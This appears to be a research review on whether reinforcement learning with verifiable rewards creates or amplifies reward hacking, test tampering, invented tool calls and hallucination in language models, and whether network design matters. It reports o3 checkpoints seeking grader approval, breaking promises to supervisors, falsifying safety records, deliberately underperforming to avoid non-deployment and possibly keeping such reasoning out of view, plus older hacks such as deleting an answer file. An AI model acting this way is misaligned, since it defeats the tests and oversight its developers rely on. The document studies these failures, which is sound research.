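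They then tried two remedies on the SynTool model. Adding a sentence to the prompt that forbade tools not explicitly provided lowered the no-tool rate only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training with DPO, using preferred answers that admitted a tool was missing or used the right tool when it was available, lowered the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the wrong-tool rate to 71.4%. However, the SynTool reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

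The two remedies Yin and colleagues tested are not enough to support their claim that this loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Both were applied to a model that had already learned to call a tool every time, and neither changed the reward that led it to do so. The runs in which Shi and colleagues rewarded refusals suggest that changing the reward can cause a much smaller loss. Yin and colleagues list new reward designs among the methods they did not test.

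## Whether the training creates these habits or strengthens existing ones

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, so if a model never tampers with a test, no update can directly make tampering more likely. This supports the view that a model learns its abilities and habits in pretraining, and RLVR mostly makes it use some of them more often. On this view, hacking and guessing begin in pretraining and RLVR amplifies them.

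### Random rewards that raised scores

Some surprising evidence that training strengthens existing habits comes from experiments with random rewards. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi compare this with a gain of 29.1 points from correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that even rewarding incorrect answers produced significant gains. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

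Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, on average, but the updates may not cancel out because of the clipping rule, which stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping limits only its decreases, whereas it limits changes in both directions for a token with a probability of 0.01. This imbalance favours what the model already tends to write, which in this case was code-style reasoning.

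Researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal.

Alternatively, the model may have memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards may have made it recall stored answers more often, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* hypothesises. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided this problem by using calculations that the model could not have seen in pretraining. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought small and unstable gains at most, and inverted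 rewards made performance collapse.

The starting model matters. In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical answers with identical random rewards.

A habit can become more common during RLVR without earning more reward than the alternatives, so a rise in hacking or guessing doesn't by itself show that the reward favored it. This is another reason to trust paired runs with different rewards more than comparisons of checkpoints. But random rewards are a poor explanation for Wu and Tang's results, where only the models that could overwrite their tests in training learned to do so.

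### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

A second line of evidence compares models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 80% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model solves only the first, for an average of 50%.

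*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this kind of trade-off in several model families and with several RLVR algorithms. It concludes that all the reasoning paths in the trained models were already present in the base models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared twenty released pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. It found that the gains came from finishing within the token limit and answering more reliably, and rarely from solving problems the models could not solve before.

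With 256 attempts, a model can happen to reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, so a high score doesn't prove that it had a sound method. Also, for a user, a method that appears once in a hundred attempts is very different from one that the model uses every time.

Training can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at or beyond a model's limit, provided guidance from a teacher on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. Scores rose both when the model had one attempt at each problem and when it had 256. This only partly answers the amplification view, because the new methods came from the teacher.

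### How rare a habit can be

Even if the amplification view is right, training can turn a very rare hack into a common one, because large training runs sample so many answers. If a model tries a hack once in 10,000 answers, a million training answers will contain about a hundred attempts. Evaluators could easily miss such a rare habit before training, so it would look new afterwards.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how the frequency of an action affects what a model learns. In its games, a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the models had learned from, models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, training strengthened the preference for the key and left the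 models worse than before.

In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had presumably learned to switch from its successes under other rules. If hacking spreads in the same way, RLVR can produce a hack in a setting where the model never tried one, even though training rewarded only behavior the model had sampled in other settings.

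The view that training strengthens existing habits fits guessing better than test tampering. Pretrained networks already produce plausible falsehoods, and Shi and colleagues' models were not very cautious even before RLVR, so the training had plenty of guesses to reinforce. Test tampering is rarer before RLVR, and some of o3's hacks combined several steps that few models would produce by chance. Pretraining may have supplied the knowledge behind each step, but it seems unlikely that the full habit already existed.

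### An o3 training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded over a single training run. They call this tendency reward-seeking. They compared four checkpoints of o3 from a run that OpenAI had aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can learn to hack its reward without any concept of a grader.

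When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a faithful model behave identically. Højmark and colleagues separated them by giving the model false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Half the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style, and the other half described users who prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is one of the styles, the measure is

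$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when users want } f$$

The gap is positive when the model follows its grader's preference and negative when it follows its users'. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law.

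Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of its three rivals trended upward during the run, with very strong statistical evidence of a rise. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less. But on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool and then use it anyway. In the documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty.

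| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. It was less honest than the early checkpoint when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The 87% was also close to its rate before it had learned from any documents, so the documents didn't create the promise-breaking.

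### How far the o3 result goes

Some of the shift could reflect better use of the documents. References to them appeared more often in the late checkpoint's reasoning, although both checkpoints could recall them when prompted directly. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers with correct recall of the preferences in the reasoning, the gap still very probably rose. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on the ten evaluations they had added.

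A simpler version of the experiment, in which the prompt stated what the grader and its rivals wanted, gave a different result. Both checkpoints tended to favor the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more than the early one. The researchers suggest that the late checkpoint more often suspected it was being tested, and they found that it was also worse at following instructions in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the two methods disagree, and the researchers prefer the method whose result matches what they expected.

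The o3 result also comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on released versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that these two explanations would be hard to tell apart in a new model.

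They had more success with two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on coding tasks until they hacked the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on a set of short programming tasks. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so hacking seems to have come with a broader attention to the grader.

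o3's attention to how it would be graded seems to have grown without much successful hacking. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments in this part of the run. Over the same period, the model reasoned more and more about how its answers would be graded or monitored, even in an evaluation where its reasoning hadn't become longer. Working out what a grader checks can also help with honest work, so a model can learn to do it without being rewarded for cheating. The loophole experiments, which rewarded the hack itself, therefore can't fully explain o3's behaviour.

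### The released o3

Højmark and colleagues' main measurements stop before OpenAI's safety training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on other tests. In one, the model could falsify safety records to avoid a penalty. The late checkpoint acted dishonestly in 95.2% of cases and the released model in 0.7%. In another, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. The late checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of cases and the released model in 10.8%. In a third test, on an impossible coding task, the rate of reasoning about graders and oversight fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

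Later training suppressed some of the behaviour very effectively but didn't remove the underlying attention to graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model falsified fewer records because it became more honest or because it learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

### Varied tasks and general strategies

A run like o3's includes many kinds of task with many graders. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for analysing such runs, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how often a model shows a trait among the training pressures that cause it. A trait can be any recognisable pattern in a model's answers, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across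 many environments.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose *B* training steps are spread evenly over *N* kinds of task. Each step strengthens a habit by one unit on that kind of task and by *t* units on every other kind. On any one kind of task, the habit grows by

$$\frac{B}{N}\big[1 + (N-1)\,t\big]$$

With 100 steps on a single kind of task, every rewarded habit grows by 100 units. If the same steps are spread over 100 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind (*t* = 0), such as exploiting a bug in one test file, grows by 1 unit. A habit that transfers half its strength (*t* = 0.5) grows by 50.5 units. Asking what the grader will check is a habit that could be useful on almost any kind of task.

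An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, adds two conditions. Reward-seeking must earn more reward on average than the alternatives, and it must transfer at least as well as the skills that compete with it. When these conditions hold, a greater variety of training tasks can make up for a lower starting frequency, so even a very rare habit of thinking about reward can come to dominate. The toy model is heavily simplified. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a model that also thinks about reward. As a commenter on the post pointed out, arithmetic also generalises well, so variety should strengthen honest general skills too.

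The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because OpenAI didn't repeat the run with less varied tasks. If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of task would reduce narrow tricks but could make reward-seeking worse. This possibility also makes the amplification view less reassuring, because training could turn an occasional habit on a few tasks into a general one.

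### Ability and inclination

Stronger models might hack more simply because they are more capable. A model can't edit a scoring script it can't find, and Gupta and Joshi note that a model can't exploit a faulty grader if it is too weak to produce the text that triggers the fault. RLVR improves coding ability, so it could raise exploit rates without increasing a model's tendency to cheat when it can.

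The best way to test this is to make cheating easy. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the model's instructions ask for one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt offers a reward for an odd one. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one did, and greater ability is unlikely to explain the increase because writing an odd number takes no skill. The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, probably not because safety training had reduced its ability to write odd numbers. The late checkpoint still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned.

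The same test shows that greater ability lets a model inclined to follow hints follow harder ones. When the researchers wrote the hint in an extremely obscure programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and still followed it.

Differences in ability can also explain little about the coding styles in Højmark and colleagues' study, since any competent model can use either kind of quotation mark. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models that hacked less were better at programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a highly capable model, hacked very little in Thaman's benchmark.

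Differences in ability still complicate the sibling comparisons, because some of the earlier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested were too weak to cheat in the harder settings. This matters less in settings such as customer service and email, where the earlier models could have misbehaved just as easily. Greater ability probably explains some of the measured differences, but it can't explain all of them.

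### Habits that pass from model to model

A distilled model can pick up habits from the model it imitates, without any reinforcement learning of its own. The models distilled from R1 invented tools much more often than the chat models they were compared with, and generally recalled facts less accurately than their base models.

Højmark and colleagues provide a cleaner example. To check their method, they used supervised fine-tuning to make a version of gpt-oss-120b that tries to please its grader. They told the model to side with the grader in situations where the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. They kept the cases where it did, removed references to the instruction from its reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on the results. On the same short programming tasks, its gap in favour of the grader over users rose from 29 to 81 percentage points. Redwood's version,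 which learned to hack through RLVR, reached 83. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had almost the same effect.

Researchers often find it easier to produce reward hacking through imitation than through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI switched to fine-tuning models on examples of exploits after its reinforcement learning runs produced little hacking.

The two routes can also work together. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, imitation supplied a few hacks and the reward amplified them.

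Imitation also makes it harder to tell where a habit began. Khalifa and colleagues took their examples from o4-mini, and the R1 distillations copied a model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. Either teacher's habit may have been created or strengthened by a reward. Chat models such as DeepSeek V3, which learned partly from an internal R1 model, may have acquired habits from reasoning models in the same way.

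### Sufficient cause, amplifier or sole origin

RLVR is not the only source of any of these behaviours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which had no reasoning mode, hacked some of METR's tasks. Pretrained models make false statements before any training on rewards, and models can learn to please a grader through imitation alone. Removing RLVR from a model's training therefore might not remove the habits.

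RLVR alone can cause test tampering if the reward has a loophole and the model tries it often enough. In Wu and Tang's experiments, access to the tests during training was enough to make hacking the usual response. The result depends on the conditions, though, since Khalifa and colleagues' Llama model didn't learn to hack even after imitating examples. For guessing, Bottman and Oblomkov showed that the choice of reward can determine whether a small model bluffs. No experiment has shown that it can also determine whether a large model invents facts in long answers.

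The evidence is strongest that RLVR amplifies existing habits. It can turn a response that a model almost never gives into its usual one, and extend it to situations where the model had never tried it. Pretraining and imitation determine which habits are available, and the reward largely determines which of them grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls part of this process "rich-get-richer" because strategies that are already common at the start tend to gain the most. Developers can therefore intervene before reinforcement learning as well as during it, by removing hacks from the demonstrations or by teaching a model to admit failure often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

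## What comparisons on one architecture say about network design

Sibling models such as DeepSeek V3 and R1-Zero share a network design, so when one sibling hacks its tasks far more often than the other, the design alone can't explain the difference. These comparisons don't show that design has no effect on hacking, because they never vary it.

### An invented example

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention layers to draw directly on any earlier token. Suppose training with an outcome reward raises a transformer's exploit rate from 1% to 12%. The table adds three possibilities for a model with a different architecture, and all the rates are invented.

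| Network | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| Other network, if design has no effect | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| Other network, if design has an added effect | 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| Other network, if design changes the effect of training | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

A researcher who tested only the transformer would get the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, the researcher needs the other network's exploit rates as well, and can then calculate the interaction:

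$$I = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{other}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{transformer}}$$

The interaction is zero if the other network also rises by 11 points, whether from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 16%, and −10 points if it rises from 1% to 2%. With an interaction of −10 points, it would be correct to blame the transformer's hacking on both its training and its design, since changing either would have prevented most of it. Evidence for one cause is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other.

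The answer also depends on whether the change in exploit rate is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the rate rises from 5% to 16% in one network and from 1% to 12% in another, both rise by 11 points, but the first roughly triples and the second grows twelvefold. Someone who expects training to multiply the exploit rate would count this as an interaction, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

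### Which models are known to share a network

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the network designs of their commercial models. Outsiders therefore can't check whether o3 and GPT-4o have similar networks, or rule out design as part of the reason o3 hacks more. Thaman notes that V3 and R1-Zero are the only sibling models in the benchmark whose weights and training documents can be verified directly. In each of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, the developer trained the second model from the first, so the network stayed the same.

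The DeepSeek pair uses a mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of its weights for each token, while the Qwen 2.5 32B pair uses all of its weights. The exploit rate rose in both pairs, so the effect isn't limited to one kind of transformer. But the pairs also differ in pretraining data, ability and the details of their reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the sizes of the increases what the design contributed.

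Starting models can respond very differently to the same training even when their networks are nearly alike. After the arithmetic-puzzle experiment, Khalifa and colleagues measured exploit rates on the HumanEval programming problems of 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 17% for Qwen3-8B. Both are ordinary transformers of about the same size, and the researchers suspect that extra pretraining on code made the first model more susceptible. If one of them had used an unusual network, readers might have attributed the difference to its design rather than to pretraining.

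### Hacking without a transformer

Reward hacking long predates today's language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2020 collection by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which gives examples of many kinds of reinforcement learning agent exploiting flawed rewards. In a famous case described by OpenAI in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of racing, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared, and scored more than human players did.

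A simulated robot learned a similar trick when people watched through a camera and judged its attempts to grasp an object. It put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Reward hacking can occur without a neural network, as evolved programs show. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, makes random changes to a program and keeps the versions that do best on tests. When a test checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and the evolved solution deleted the file, which is test tampering by the usual definition.

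These cases are good evidence that neither a transformer nor pretraining on text is necessary for reward hacking. Selecting for a score can be enough if the process reaches a loophole. But people collected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often reward hacking happens with each design. The tasks are also too different from modern programming work for a fair comparison with transformers.

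### Different networks and rewards in image captioning

Research on image captions comes closest to a real version of the invented table. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared several captioning systems that used a recurrent network, which reads and writes one word at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Some versions were trained only to imitate human captions, while others were also trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on CIDEr, an automatic score for how closely a caption resembles human ones. This is an outcome reward, although it gives partial credit instead of just 0 or 1.

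Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) later made the same comparison in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, using two networks. They describe one of these, AoA, as an extension of the transformer. The table gives the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Study | Network | Attention to image regions | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
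| Rohrbach and colleagues | LRCN | No | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| | FC | No | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| | Att2In | Yes | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| | TopDown | Yes | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| | TopDown-BB | Yes | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Biten and colleagues | UpDown | Yes | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| | AoA | Yes | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| | UpDown, given object labels | Yes | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| | AoA, given object labels | Yes | 7.1% | 7.8% |

In the 2018 results, hallucination rose after reinforcement learning in all three networks that attend to image regions, but in neither of the networks that don't. With 5,000 test images, a difference of about one point could easily be due to chance, but TopDown's rise of 5.2 points could not. The reward's effect therefore seems to have depended on the network. The attention networks also started with much lower rates, so they had more room to get worse.

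However, this pattern can depend on how a network writes captions and what input it receives. Rohrbach and colleagues normally kept the five most promising partial captions as a network wrote. When they kept only one, Att2In's rate after reinforcement learning fell from 12.2% to 10.8%. The systems trained only by imitation did worse with this simpler procedure, so Att2In's rate before reinforcement learning would have been above 10.8%, reversing the apparent effect of the reward. In the later study, the reward's effect on UpDown also changed direction when the network received a list of the objects in the image.

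Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. They also tested a system trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. Its hallucination rate was 8.2%, compared with 10.7% for the version trained by imitation, so training objectives other than CIDEr can reduce hallucination.

Results in machine translation are similar. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) found that recurrent translation systems sometimes wrote sentences unrelated to the original, and that adding a common word to the start of the source text could trigger this. A very small transformer hallucinated less often, but the researchers' changes to the source text still made it hallucinate about 15% of the time.

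Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, reduced translation hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text with minimum risk training. Like reinforcement learning, this method scores the system's own complete translations. Ordinary training shows the system only correct earlier words, so it gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Scoring complete outputs can therefore make a model more reliable, depending on what the score measures.

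### Recurrent and hybrid language models

Several newer language models replace some or all of their attention layers with recurrent layers. Many are state-space models, a modern kind of recurrent network that includes Mamba. Models that keep some attention layers are called hybrids. In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) compared recurrent and hybrid models with transformers on 20 hallucination tasks and found that neither group hallucinated more overall.

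Huang and colleagues did find large differences on particular tasks. On PopQA, which tests knowledge of little-known facts, the transformer Falcon answered 17.5% of the questions correctly and its recurrent relative FalconMamba answered 0.7%. On MemoTrap, where the model has to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending, FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. The researchers suggest that recurrent models store fewer rare facts but follow the text in the prompt more closely.

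The PopQA result is doubtful evidence for this. FalconMamba averaged 39.9 across the group of question-answering tests that includes PopQA, against Falcon's 33.0, so its score of almost zero on PopQA looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than a near-total lack of knowledge. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network design.

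Huang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment on Llama 3 8B. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers on ordinary text. For comparison, they reset the same proportions of attention layers and retrained them on the same text. They then fine-tuned all four versions on the same instructions. The table gives their faithfulness scores, where a higher score means that answers stick more closely to the instructions and text provided.

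| Version of Llama 3 8B | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| A quarter of attention layers replaced by Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Half of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Half of attention layers replaced by Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Instruction tuning improved the transformers by more than 4 points and the hybrids by less than 0.2. Huang and colleagues take this as support for their view that such tuning makes transformers, but not recurrent or hybrid models, more faithful. The difference could reflect an interaction between design and training. However, each transformer ended within 0.4 points of the matching hybrid, so the tuning may instead have completed the transformers' recovery from the reset. Factuality scores hardly differed between the designs at any stage.

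### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a blank passage and fills in tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, using the words on both sides of each gap. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares two such models with ordinary ones. The cleaner comparison is between Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. On precise factual questions, 92.5% of Dream's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 89.1% of Qwen's. Dream also accepted invented things as real slightly more often, in 98.5% of cases compared with 94.1%.

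The high rates for both are unsurprising because these were pretrained models. Guo and Tan acknowledge that turning Qwen into a diffusion model changed its weights and may have changed the knowledge stored in them. Some of the diffusion models' passages also broke off, kept meaningless fragments, or suddenly switched to mathematics or programming, which are failures quite unlike confident false claims.

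Results for diffusion models that describe images are mixed. According to *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), Dream-VL hallucinated less than any other model tested, but another diffusion model, Dimple, did worse than an ordinary model with the same training data. When Dimple used its normal diffusion process, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 16.2% when it generated text more like an ordinary model. Its weights were the same both times, so the way a model generates text can affect how much it hallucinates.

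None of these studies trained its models with RLVR. No one seems to have published a controlled measurement of reward hacking in a state-space, hybrid or diffusion language model after RLVR, although developers' reports on these models may contain relevant figures. Few studies therefore both vary the network design and examine RLVR.

### How design could matter indirectly

A network's design could affect hacking by changing how reliably a hack passes compared with an honest attempt. A design that makes a hack harder to carry out or the honest task easier would make hacking less rewarding relative to honest attempts.

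Network design affects recall, among other abilities. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a full attention layer can need 512 mebibytes of memory for a text of about 32,000 tokens, because it stores information about every token. A recurrent layer in their model needs about 1 mebibyte however long the text is, but a fixed-size memory makes exact copying difficult. On a test of retrieval from long texts, the purely recurrent Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 at about 4,000 tokens and 4.7 at 32,000. Olmo Hybrid, which keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, scored 92.7 and 86.4 at the same lengths.

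Poor recall could make special-casing harder, because the model has to reproduce the tests' expected values. It could also make the model more likely to call a tool that doesn't exist, if the model can no longer retrieve the list of tools it was given. Network design could therefore affect reward hacking and fabricated tool use in opposite directions.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer trained in nearly the same way. The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better, but its advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase. It was better at keeping track of which person or thing had which property, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. If tracking changing values also helps a hybrid write correct programs, its honest attempts will succeed more often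 and it will gain less from hacking, though Li and Merrill didn't test this.

The ability to reason at length also matters for reward hacking. After the same stages of fine-tuning and preference training, Olmo Hybrid scored 4.5 points higher than Olmo 3 on a test of general knowledge, but scored 10.2 against Olmo 3's 20.4 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data suited the transformer better, and they also had trouble with numerical errors in the software. Exploiting a loophole increases reward more for a model that often fails at long problems. Such a model may also be worse at finding complicated exploits, so weaker long reasoning could increase or decrease hacking overall.

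Network design also affects how many answers a developer can sample with a given amount of compute. Merrill and colleagues estimated the compute needed to generate about 1.7 million answers of up to 32,000 tokens for reinforcement learning. With the settings that avoided the numerical errors, Olmo 3 would need about 73,800 GPU-hours and Olmo Hybrid about 58,900. A developer could sample about a quarter more answers from the hybrid in the same number of GPU-hours. If both models attempted a rare hack in the same share of answers, the hybrid's training would include about a quarter more attempts.

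### The missing experiment

Researchers would have to train several kinds of network under several rewards to measure the effect of design. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be a good starting point because they are close in size, pretraining data and training method. Merrill and colleagues only began to explore RLVR for the hybrid, mainly by measuring its speed, and they say they haven't considered what the design change means for safety.

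An experiment on reward hacking could train a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model under three separate conditions: with a sound grader, with a grader that has a loophole, and with the same loophole plus a penalty for using it. Every model would then be tested on the same new problems with the loophole open. A similar experiment on hallucination could extend Yu and colleagues' proposed experiment from a single base model to several networks.

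Matching the models beforehand would be difficult because one design may learn more than another from the same amount of text. Olmo Hybrid, for example, reached the same score on a general knowledge test as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens. Researchers could make the models equally capable by stopping the better learner early, but it would then have seen less text. Matching on ability also removes any effect that design has through ability, and developers choosing a network would want to know about that effect too. The experiment should therefore include one comparison matched on training text and another matched on ability.

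The models also need similar opportunities to discover the hack. Researchers could measure how often each model tries the hack before training and use a few demonstrations of it to bring the rates closer together. They could repeat the comparison without demonstrations to see which models find the hack on their own.

Training three networks on each of three rewards, with five repetitions per combination, would require 45 runs for each kind of matching. Wu and Tang's small models learned to hack within 200 steps, so a small version of the experiment seems feasible.

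Diffusion models would be harder to include. GRPO relies on the probability of each token given the tokens before it, which a diffusion model doesn't directly provide. Researchers would have to change both the training algorithm and the way the model generates text, so either could cause a difference in hacking.
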